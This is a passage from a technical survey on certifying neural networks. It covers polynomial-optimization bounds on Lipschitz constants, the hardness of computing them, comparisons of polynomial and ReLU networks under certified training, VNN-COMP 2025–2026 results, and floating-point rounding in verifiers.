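p(v, s) = Σ vᵢ Wⱼᵢ sⱼ cⱼ

Latorre and colleagues call p the norm-gradient polynomial. Its maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

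The bound can be loose because the derivatives in a real network cannot vary independently. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x) from earlier always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But here p = v(s₁ − s₂), which reaches 1 when one ReLU is on and the other is off. In general, p is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every s is 0 or 1. The maximum is therefore the steepest slope over all on/off patterns, including patterns that no input produces.

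### The two-input example

The network |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| from the first section uses four ReLUs and equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is therefore 2.

The quickest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 systematic review, derives the Euclidean version of this bound from the rule for composed functions. In the maximum norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights going into one neuron. This is 2 for the hidden layer and 4 for the output layer, so the bound is 8.

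The norm-gradient polynomial is

p = (v₁ + v₂)(s₁ − s₂) + (v₁ − v₂)(s₃ − s₄)

Both differences of s lie between −1 and 1, so p is at most |v₁ + v₂| + |v₁ − v₂|, which is at most 2. Polynomial optimization therefore gives the true constant. It can do so because, unlike the product of layer constants, it uses the fact that v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ can't both be large.

### Krivine's certificate

This argument relied on the symmetry of the example. LiPopt needs a method that works for any p, so it uses a theorem that Krivine published in 1964.

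Proving that p never exceeds λ means showing that λ − p is never negative. If every variable x lies between 0 and 1, then x and 1 − x are nonnegative, and so are all products of such factors. By Krivine's theorem, if λ − p is strictly positive on the whole box, it equals a sum of these products with positive weights. Such a sum is a proof that anyone can check by multiplying it out.

If we limit the degree of the products to k, finding the sum is a linear program that minimizes λ. The unknowns are λ and the weights, and the constraints are that every coefficient must match on both sides. A larger k never gives a worse bound, and the bounds converge to the maximum of p as k grows. The smallest usable k is the degree of p, which is the number of hidden layers plus one.

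In the example, write a for s₁ − s₂ and b for s₃ − s₄. At degree 3 there is an exact certificate:

2 − p = ½[(1 − a)(1 + v₁)(1 + v₂) + (1 + a)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) + (1 − b)(1 + v₁)(1 − v₂) + (1 + b)(1 − v₁)(1 + v₂)]

No factor is negative. (Factors like 1 − a are sums of allowed ones, since 1 − a = (1 − s₁) + s₂.) At degree 2, the best possible bound is 4. The useful products at that degree are those that give the planes CROWN-style verifiers use to bound a product, and they bound each vᵢsⱼ separately.

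Latorre and colleagues also consider a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces each variable between −1 and 1 with a vector of length at most 1, and the product of two variables with the dot product of their vectors. Ordinary numbers correspond to vectors along a single line. Allowing other directions may raise the maximum but cannot lower it, and a solver can then find the best vectors in polynomial time.

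In the example, the solver can make v₁ and v₂ perpendicular. Then v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ both have length √2, and p reaches 2√2.

| Method | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 8 |
| Linear program, degree 2 | 4 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.83 |
| Linear program, degree 3 | 2 (exact) |

### Using the network's sparsity

The number of products grows quickly. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 884 variables, which form about 1.6 million products of degree up to 2 and about 924 million of degree up to 3.

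LiPopt reduces this number with a sparse version of Krivine's theorem, which Weisser and colleagues proved in 2018. It sorts the variables into overlapping groups and multiplies only variables from the same group. This works if p is a sum of polynomials that each use variables from a single group.

For each neuron in the last hidden layer, LiPopt forms a group from that neuron and everything earlier in the network that has a path to it. Every path to the output passes through exactly one neuron of the last hidden layer, so each term of p fits into one group.

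In a fully connected network this saves very little. Each group contains all 784 inputs, so only products that combine different hidden neurons disappear. At degree 3, the number of products falls from 924 million to 892 million. But if each hidden neuron has only ten inputs, a group has 11 variables and 2,300 products, and the whole program has at most 230,000 products.

Convolutional networks also benefit, because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. This patch widens with each earlier layer, so the group forms a pyramid whose size grows with the cube of the depth.

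For the bounds to converge to the maximum of p, the groups must overlap in a certain orderly way (the running intersection property). Groups from a fully connected network always do, but those from a network with missing connections may not. In that case the program still gives a valid upper bound, but raising the degree may not bring it down to the maximum.

### A pruned digit classifier

Latorre and colleagues first tested LiPopt on random networks with one or two hidden layers. It was competitive with the semidefinite relaxation at the lowest possible degree, and one degree higher it gave tighter bounds in every configuration.

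They then trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and removed 95% of its weights, which didn't reduce its test accuracy. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8:

| Method | Value | Relative to the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from 50,000 sampled gradients | 84.2 | 1 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 | 1.05 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 | 1.12 |
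| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 | 1.17 |
| Product of layer constants | 691.5 | 8.21 |

The true constant must lie between 84.2 and 88.3, so LiPopt's bound is within 5% of it. Any of the first three methods certifies a radius about eight times larger than the product of layer constants does, and the differences among the three are modest by comparison. The result also depends on the pruning, since the full network would have made the linear programs far larger.

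LiPopt can also bound the local Lipschitz constant on a region of inputs. The verifier first bounds each neuron's input on the region, for example with the line bounds described earlier, and uses these bounds to narrow the range of each activation's derivative. If a ReLU is on throughout the region, its derivative s is exactly 1. On random networks, the local Lipschitz bounds were clearly lower than the global ones.

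### Encoding the ReLU with polynomials

LiPopt doesn't record which inputs switch a neuron on. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, add this information. They describe y = max(0, x) by the conditions

- y(y − x) = 0
- y ≥ x and y ≥ 0

and its derivative u by

- u(u − 1) = 0
- (u − ½)x ≥ 0

The first condition on u makes it 0 or 1, and the second makes it 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. The optimization problem now contains the input and the neurons' values as well as the derivatives, so it excludes on/off patterns that no input produces, apart from a complication at x = 0.

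Chen and colleagues bound the maximum with semidefinite programs from Lasserre's hierarchy, a sequence of relaxations that converges to the exact answer. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, explain why the hierarchy is hard to scale. At step r, a problem with n variables needs a matrix with (n + r choose r) rows. Sparsity doesn't help enough here, because each hidden neuron's weighted sum links it to all of its inputs. In a digit classifier, a single neuron and its inputs form a group of 785 variables, and the group's matrix at the second step would have 309,291 rows.

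Chen and colleagues compromise by using second-step matrices only for tiny groups, such as one neuron's input and its derivative, and a single first-step matrix for all variables together. The weighted sums enter only through this large matrix, which has 2,569 rows for a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons.

The advantage over LiPopt depends on how dense the network is. For a random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, the global bounds and solver times were:

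| Connections per neuron | Sampled lower bound | Chen and colleagues | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.45 (3 s) | 1.55 (2 s) | 1.43 (128 s) |
| 40 | 1.56 | 2.05 (8 s) | 2.86 (10 s) | out of memory |
| 60 | 1.65 | 2.41 (9 s) | 3.85 (21 s) | out of memory |
| 80 | 1.86 | 2.68 (10 s) | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory |

The two methods are about equally good on sparse networks, but on the fully connected network Chen and colleagues' method gives a much better bound in a seventh of the time.

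Two hidden layers are harder for their method, because p then has cubic terms, which the first-step matrix doesn't contain. On a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, they used a variant that needs less computation and adds small matrices for these terms. With up to 40 connections per neuron, it gave a bound of 1.16 in 166 seconds. LiPopt gave 1.68 in 5 seconds at degree 3 and 0.85 in almost eight hours at degree 4.

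On a real digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, LiPopt ran out of memory on an 8 GB laptop, even at degree 3. Chen and colleagues got a global upper bound of 14.56 in 3.4 hours, while the basic semidefinite relaxation of their problem gave 17.85 in 48 minutes. Sampling gave a lower bound of 9.69. Restricting the inputs to a box of radius 0.1 lowered their upper bound only to 12.70.

### One constant for many inputs

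The calculation takes hours, so repeating it for every image would be impractical. Chen and colleagues therefore computed one constant for each pair of classes, on a box that contains all valid images, and used these constants for all 10,000 test digits. They also compared their method with LiPopt on a small two-class network with 80 inputs, using a million random points.

| Radius | Small network, LiPopt | Small network, Chen and colleagues | Digits, Chen and colleagues |
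|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 87.5 | 98.8 |
| 0.03 | 4.8 | 62.5 | 95.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 90.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 67.6 |

*Share of inputs whose predicted class provably stays the same, in percent.*

These figures include images that the network misclassifies, so they are not certified accuracies. The random points for the small network are also unrepresentative of its data. The training points lie about 1 or 2 from the origin, while a typical random point in the test box is about 15 away. The comparison between the methods is still fair, since both used the same network and the same points.

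The impressive result for digits is due mostly to how the network was trained. Raghunathan and colleagues included a semidefinite bound in the training loss, which keeps the network's slopes small. Their own method had already certified 65% of the images at radius 0.1.

### The derivative at the kink

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the chain rule can go wrong there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example

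2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

which is just a complicated way to write x. Its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0. At x = 0 it therefore reports a slope of 2. A method that took the largest slope the chain rule returns would get the wrong constant.

The encoding of Chen and colleagues has the same problem. For max(0, x) − max(0, x), their conditions force both derivatives to agree when x isn't zero. At x = 0, each can independently be 0 or 1, so the largest slope is 1 when it should be 0. Chen and colleagues prove that their encoding never underestimates the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. Latorre and colleagues assumed a smooth activation for LiPopt, but this proof also justifies using LiPopt's bound for ReLU networks, because LiPopt allows every derivative that Chen and colleagues allow.

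With other activations, the computed Lipschitz constant can be too small, which is unsafe for verification. For example, max(x, x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but if a program sets the gradient of the maximum to zero whenever its two arguments are equal, the chain rule gives a slope of 0 for every x. Chen and colleagues mention this because many image classifiers contain layers that take maximums.

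Jordan and Dimakis show that the chain rule is reliable for ReLU networks in general position. Roughly, this means that the surfaces where different ReLUs switch don't overlap more than they have to. With a single input, for example, no two ReLUs may switch at the same point. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition. It also helps explain the overestimate in the example above, because shifting one ReLU by a tiny δ gives max(0, x) − max(0, x − δ), which does have slope 1 between 0 and δ.

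### How hard the exact constant is

For networks in general position, Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact local Lipschitz constant with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, treats each derivative as a yes-or-no variable and writes backpropagation as linear constraints. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect it to scale to the largest image classifiers and propose it mainly as a reference for judging faster methods.

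Exponential time is probably unavoidable. Computing the constant is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and with two hidden layers even approximating it within any factor is NP-hard. The second result follows from the hardness of verification. It is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a network f with one hidden layer is ever positive. Suppose we apply one more ReLU to the output of f. If f is never positive, the new network is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise its Lipschitz constant is positive, so an approximation within any factor would distinguish the two cases.

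Having few inputs helps only a little, because Froese and colleagues' lower bound on the running time of verification also applies to computing Lipschitz constants. For deep networks, computing the constant is hard even with one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses such networks to prove that the constant is also hard to approximate for a type of optimization problem common in control engineering.

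The two-input example belongs to an easier class of networks, which are convex because all their output weights are positive. Without biases, the Lipschitz constant of such a network in the maximum norm is its largest output at a corner of the box where every input lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the output is 2 at all four corners. A network with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners to check, which is manageable for small d regardless of the number of neurons.

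This shortcut doesn't exist for the Euclidean norm. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that one can't do much better than checking all the linear pieces, even for convex networks with one hidden layer. Several groups found proofs around the same time, one of them using a pipeline of AI agents.

### Doubly non-negative relaxations

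A semidefinite relaxation can also bound the network's output directly, without a Lipschitz constant. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) work with an especially tight version for ReLU networks.

They split each neuron into two nonnegative numbers, the output y and the difference y − x between output and input. For a ReLU, one of the two is always zero, so their product is zero. The relaxation replaces all products of such numbers with the entries of a matrix. The standard version requires only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but products of nonnegative numbers can't be negative, so one can also require every entry to be nonnegative. A matrix that meets both conditions is called doubly non-negative. (An even stricter condition would make the relaxation exact, as Brown and colleagues showed in 2022, but checking it is NP-hard.)

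On small random networks, the doubly non-negative relaxation gave the exact answer in all but two instances, while the standard relaxation became looser as the networks grew. But the doubly non-negative relaxation is hard to solve. A general solver's running time grows with the cube of the matrix size, and the solver ran out of memory in one test with 11 neurons per layer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This leaves far fewer unknowns, but the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. A local minimum can be higher than the global one, in which case it isn't a safe lower bound. They use a second calculation to try to prove that the minimum is global. This succeeded for 84% to 100% of the networks, depending on their size.

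However, the second calculation is currently a semidefinite program as large as the original, so a user who wants a proof loses the speedup. The test networks were also tiny, most with two inputs and untrained weights. Whether the relaxation stays this tight on trained networks is an open question.

A verifier usually solves one program for each rival class. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that covers all rival classes at once, to reduce the number of programs.

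### Faster estimators

Most recent estimators of Lipschitz constants build on LipSDP, a semidefinite method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. For example, max(0, 3x) − max(0, 2x) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but adding the two ReLUs' maximum slopes, 3 and 2, gives a bound of 5. LipSDP uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative, so the second slope can only subtract from the first, which lowers the bound to 3.

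LipSDP measures distance in the Euclidean norm. Converting its bound to the maximum norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for a digit image. In the experiments of Latorre and colleagues, this factor made LipSDP uncompetitive with LiPopt.

LipSDP also solves one large matrix problem for the whole network. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) replaces it with a sequence of small problems, one per layer. Their next version, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2026), computes local constants by narrowing each neuron's range of slopes on the given region, much as LiPopt does. On very small regions, its bounds approach the actual size of the derivative.

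Part of the gain from these methods arises because the product of layer constants depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing the weights going into a ReLU by 10 and multiplying the weights coming out by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the product a lot. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the scaling that minimizes this product for a three-layer digit classifier.

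| Method | Euclidean bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 26.78 | – |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling alone achieved more than half the improvement in about a tenth of the time. The best and worst bounds differ by a much smaller factor here than on the pruned classifier, where the product was eight times too large. Kuang and colleagues cite cases in which the product was more than 10²⁰ times too large.

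All semidefinite methods of this type ignore the biases, which determine where each ReLU switches and therefore whether the steep parts of different neurons coincide or cancel. Their bounds must hold for the worst-case biases. Kuang and colleagues construct networks that all have the same bound, but whose true constants range from zero to a value proportional to the width, depending only on the biases.

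### Local constants of polynomial networks

If we replace the absolute values in the two-input example with squares, the network computes 2x₁² + 2x₂². Its partial derivatives are 4x₁ and 4x₂. On the box [−1, 1]², the sum of their absolute values is largest at the corners, where it equals 8, so the local constant is 8. The network has no finite constant on the whole plane. If both inputs stay within r of zero, the constant is 8r, which is smaller than the ReLU network's constant of 2 when r is less than ¼.

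Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets*, derive a quick bound for product-based networks. In the simplest case, the network multiplies k linear maps U₁z, …, U_kz entry by entry and applies an output matrix C. If every input lies between −1 and 1, its constant in the maximum norm is at most

k · ‖C‖ · ‖U₁‖ · … · ‖U_k‖

where the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The product rule explains the formula. The derivative has k terms, each of which differentiates one factor and leaves the other k − 1, and those factors can't exceed their norms on this box. The squares in the example correspond to k = 2, with all three norms equal to 2, so the bound is 16. The true constant is 8.

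This bound resembles the product of layer constants for ReLU networks, and it also does not account for cancellation. Zhu and colleagues use it mainly in training, where they limit the norms of the matrices. This made their networks more accurate and harder to attack.

An exact local constant is hard to compute for polynomial networks too. A network with one layer of squares and no biases computes xᵀMx for some matrix M. If M has no negative eigenvalues, the local constant on the box [−1, 1]ⁿ is twice the network's maximum output on that box. For the maximum-cut network from earlier, the constant is therefore twice the size of the largest cut, which is NP-hard to find. On a Euclidean ball of radius r, the constant is 2r times the largest eigenvalue, which is easy to compute.

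Krivine's certificate works for polynomial networks as well, and more directly than for ReLU networks. The derivatives are themselves polynomials in the input, so there is no need for free variables in their place. In fact, there is no need for a Lipschitz constant at all, since the certificate can bound the output itself. For the example,

4 − 2x₁² − 2x₂² = 2(1 − x₁)(1 + x₁) + 2(1 − x₂)(1 + x₂)

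proves that the output never exceeds its true maximum of 4. The Lipschitz constant gives a worse answer. The output is 0 at the origin and changes by at most 8 per unit of distance, so it could be as high as 8 at the edge of the box. The steepest slope occurs only at the corners, but the Lipschitz bound assumes it everywhere.

Size is again the obstacle. A fully connected polynomial network with 784 inputs and degree 4 would need about 250 billion products, and pruning or local connections would have to remove nearly all of them. Latorre et al. and Chen et al. tested their methods only on ReLU-like networks.

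## Polynomial and ReLU networks compared on the same tasks

Most of the experiments described so far test a verifier on only one kind of network. Khedr and Shoukry compared the two directly by training both kinds for the same tasks, image classification and drone control, and then trying to certify them. In both experiments the bounding method changed along with the activation, so the results are hard to interpret.

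### Image classifiers trained for certification

For certified training, Khedr and Shoukry minimize

(1 − λ) · (loss on the image) + λ · (loss at the worst-case scores)

where the worst-case scores come from the bounds on a box around the image, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger λ favors weights that are easy to certify over weights that classify well.

Khedr and Shoukry took the ReLU results, six architectures and the training setup from SoK, a benchmark that Li, Xie and Li published in 2020. They computed bounds for the DeepBern-Nets with Bern-IBP. The benchmark's ReLU networks were trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear bounds.

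| Architecture | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 72 / 68 | 31 / 25 | 38 / 33 | 28 / 27 |
| Fully connected B | 86 / 85 | 57 / 54 | 39 / 37 | 26 / 25 |
| Fully connected C | 80 / 80 | 51 / 22 | 36 / 32 | 31 / 30 |
| Convolutional A | 95 / 95 | 82 / 88 | 45 / 46 | 31 / 34 |
| Convolutional B | 95 / 94 | 77 / 85 | 49 / 49 | 37 / 35 |
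| Convolutional C | 87 / 89 | 72 / 87 | 38 / 51 | 32 / 38 |

*Certified accuracy in percent at each radius, with the polynomial network before the slash and the ReLU network after it.*

The polynomial network is ahead in 13 of the 24 pairs and the ReLU network in 8, with an average difference of a quarter of a point. The results differ by architecture. The polynomial version is ahead in 11 of the 12 fully connected pairs and tied in the other, while the ReLU version is ahead in 8 of the 12 convolutional pairs and behind in 2.

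The convolutional networks matter more because they have the best results. With the best architecture for each column, polynomial networks get 95, 82, 49 and 37%, and ReLU networks get 95, 88, 51 and 38%.

The largest gap, 51% against 22%, probably reflects a bad training run. The same architecture did equally well with both activations at radius 0.1, and another fully connected ReLU network reached 54% at radius 0.3. An unlucky training run may also have hurt the polynomial version of convolutional network C, which trails by 13 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Half of the pairs differ by two points or less, and one figure per network is not enough to distinguish such differences from chance.

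### Other differences between the networks

Khedr and Shoukry trained for a fixed number of epochs, as the benchmark does, and did not slowly increase the radius as the best recipes do. They explicitly don't claim the best possible results. This is reasonable for a controlled comparison, but better training could change the ranking.

The verifiers also differed. Each ReLU figure is the highest that any method in the benchmark achieved for that network, while each polynomial figure comes from a single pass of Bern-IBP. A stronger verifier might therefore raise the polynomial results. However, the polynomial networks had an extra setting to tune, the degree.

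The parameter counts are similar but not equal. This is probably a minor problem for the fully connected networks, since a degree-4 activation adds only five coefficients to a neuron that may have hundreds of incoming weights.

A more serious gap is that the table omits clean accuracy. A network that labels every image a dog is perfectly robust, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%, because the dataset has ten equally common classes. Raising λ also trades accuracy for robustness, though less drastically. Without the clean accuracies, readers can't tell whether the networks on one side of the table lost more accuracy in exchange for certified robustness.

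Shoukry's group at the University of California, Irvine, ran both comparisons, and it also invented DeepBern-Nets and developed BERN-NN and BernBRS. An independent replication would be very valuable.

### The quadrotor

For the second comparison, Khedr and Shoukry used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Its state x has six coordinates and changes according to

ẋ = Ax + Bu

where a network computes the control signal u from x. They trained ReLU controllers and polynomial controllers on the same data, with the same architectures and the same procedure.

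They then bounded the states the drone could reach over six steps, using CROWN and α-CROWN for the ReLU controllers and Bern-IBP for the polynomial ones. The error of each computed set was

e = (V̂ − V) / V

where V̂ is its volume and V is the true volume, estimated from a large number of simulated runs. The polynomial controllers had much smaller errors.

Volume in six dimensions exaggerates differences, though. A set that is 10% too long in every direction has 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77 times the correct volume, a 77% error. Looseness in the bounds also carries over from one step to the next. A small advantage in bounding the controller can therefore become a large advantage in volume after six steps.

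A different tool might also have helped the ReLU controllers. In tests by Fatnassi and colleagues, BERN-NN usually gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN on small ReLU controllers. Splitting the input region was another option, since halving each of the six inputs produces only 64 boxes. The experiment shows that Bern-IBP on a polynomial controller can beat line bounds computed without splitting on a similar ReLU controller, but not how much of the advantage comes from the activation.

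### What ReLU verifiers can do now

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, is the best source on current ReLU verifiers. Each instance has a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks.

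The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 instances solved.

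The overall share depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the instances concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them its share is 91%. Its results on some of the other benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
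| Logic puzzles written as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property on a network with 138 million parameters, where the properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. It left more than a third of the instances unresolved on transformers almost 2,000 times smaller.

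The logic puzzles are random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks using gadgets like those in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, so even networks built this way can be manageable at this size.

### Polynomials in the competition

None of the benchmarks with a published description uses polynomial activations. (Four new benchmarks in the 2026 extended track don't have a description yet.) Squares and products do occur alongside other operations:

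- The power-grid networks contain ReLUs, sigmoids, sines and cosines, plus quadratic terms in the part that checks the physical constraints.
- The vision transformers multiply computed quantities together in their attention layers.
- An image benchmark from Collins Aerospace contains squares and has 1.2 million inputs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all six instances, so there was nothing to prove.

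The power-grid results are encouraging, with 68 of 69 instances solved. NeuralSAT solved 48 and PyRAT 40, so the choice of verifier matters a lot on networks like these. But the results don't show how the tools would handle a deep network with only polynomial activations.

One benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable. Its designers deliberately made it simpler for ReLU tools by training a small ReLU network to replace the drone's equations of motion. This removed the sines and cosines, leaving ReLU as the only nonlinearity.

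The largest polynomial networks with robustness proofs have one to three million parameters. Bern-IBP certified images on a network with 1.2 million parameters, and VPN certified only 4.8% of the images on one with about 2.8 million. Exact methods have reached networks with eight inputs. The largest polynomial networks are about as big as the image classifiers in the competition, apart from VGG16, but they are much less accurate.

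### Accuracy given up for certifiability

Kaulen, who proposed one of the new 2026 benchmarks, trained ReLU classifiers with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results from Ladner and colleagues beside those for polynomial networks from earlier sections.

| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct answers |
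|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, seven layers | 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 79 |
| ReLU, seven wider layers | 2/255 | 85.4 | 60.3 | 71 |
| Product-based, degree 2 | 2/255 | 63.5 | 25.4 | 40 |
| DeepBern-Net, degree 6 | 2/255 | 46.8 | 33.5 | 72 |
| DeepBern-Net, degree 4 | 2/255 | 54.7 | 14.7 | 27 |
| ReLU, seven layers | 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 62 |
| ReLU, seven wider layers | 8/255 | 57.7 | 34.6 | 60 |

*All figures in percent. The clean accuracies of the DeepBern-Nets may not belong to the networks certified at this radius.*

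At 2/255, the ReLU networks have much higher clean and certified accuracy. These results don't isolate the effect of the activation, because the DeepBern-Nets in these rows used adversarial rather than certified training. With certified training, the best DeepBern-Net reached 49% certified accuracy at 2/255, still 17 points behind. At 8/255 it reached 37%, slightly more than the ReLU networks in the table, but its clean accuracy is missing.

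Training for certifiability at a larger radius greatly lowers accuracy, in ReLU networks as well as polynomial ones. The seven-layer ReLU network's clean accuracy drops from 83.5% to 57.2% when the training radius goes from 2/255 to 8/255.

The results for the wider network at 2/255 show how much certified accuracy depends on the verifier. This network has higher clean accuracy than the narrower one but lower certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If every image that timed out were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust but take longer to verify.

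### Replacing a trained ReLU

For encrypted inference, an engineer may want to carry a proof about the trained ReLU network over to its polynomial replacement. This requires a bound on the difference between the two networks.

If each score of the polynomial network is within η of the corresponding ReLU score on the whole box, the two networks' margins differ by at most 2η. A proof that the ReLU margin stays above 2η therefore also proves that the polynomial network's margin stays positive. The bound η has to hold for every input in the box, so measuring the difference on test images isn't enough.

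For a single ReLU on [−R, R], the best quadratic is

t²/(2R) + t/2 + R/16

and its largest error is R/16. This seems small, but the errors of many neurons can add up. Take one hidden layer of 100 neurons with R = 1, each of which enters the margin with weight 0.1 or −0.1. Replacing all the ReLUs could shift the margin by as much as 100 · 0.1 / 16 = 0.625.

Raising the degree reduces the error only slowly, because polynomials approximate the corner at zero poorly. For a large degree n, the smallest possible error is roughly 0.14R/n, so halving the error requires doubling the degree.

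The approximation also gets much worse outside its interval. At t = 3R the quadratic gives about 6.06R, while the ReLU gives 3R. A proof must therefore show that every neuron's input stays between −R and R. In a deep network, later layers can also magnify the errors from earlier ones. The quadratic's slope reaches 1.5 at t = R, where the ReLU's slope is 1.

Verifying the polynomial network directly avoids all this. But η is still needed when the polynomial network only approximates the network of interest, as with the one Albool and Shoukry trained to imitate part of TinyBERT. Their guarantees cover the imitation, so a proof about TinyBERT itself would need a bound on how much the imitation differs from the original over the whole box.

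### Rounding error

Nearly all proofs in this field are about networks that compute with exact real numbers. In practice, networks round after every operation, and so do most verifiers, so a computed lower bound of 0.0000001 on the margin may not prove that the network's margin is positive.

The standard remedy is to round outward, taking every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers say that it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, but they don't say the same of graphics processors, where most of the fast verifiers run.

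Even checking a counterexample can be difficult. In 2025 the competition's organizers found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. So Kaulen and colleagues scored everything twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and can report a false property as proved, rose from 55 to 437.

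A tolerance relaxes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed version. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the allowed input region. If its output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

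The organizers can't check claimed proofs either, unless another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

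Polynomials can make rounding worse because large terms may nearly cancel. For example, (t − 1)⁶ is 10⁻¹² at t = 1.01, but its expansion in powers of t has terms as large as 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors in those terms are around a millionth, which is enough to give the result the wrong sign.

The Bernstein form reduces this problem. On [0, 2], the Bernstein coefficients of (t − 1)⁶ alternate between 1 and −1. Near t = 1, the absolute values of the terms add up to about 1 in this form, compared with about 64 in powers of t, so the possible rounding error is much smaller. It is still larger than 10⁻¹², so a strict proof would need outward rounding here too.

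### The experiment that is missing

To compare the two activations fairly, one would first train networks of each kind with the same computing budget and tuning effort, using several values of λ. This would give a curve of certified accuracy against clean accuracy for each kind, so one could compare them wherever their clean accuracies match. Repeating each run with different random starting weights would show which differences are larger than expected by chance.

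Both sets of networks should then go through the same general verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, on the same hardware and with the same time limit. After that, each kind should be tested with the best specialized method available. For Bernstein activations this might be Bern-IBP inside a branch-and-bound search, and for product-based networks it would include VPN.

Running an equally strong attack on every network would show how much robustness the verifier might have failed to prove. Without these attacks, we can't tell whether a network is more robust or just easier to certify.

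The comparison should also include networks trained only adversarially. Certified training optimizes a network using one bounding method, which may give that method an advantage when the network is verified.

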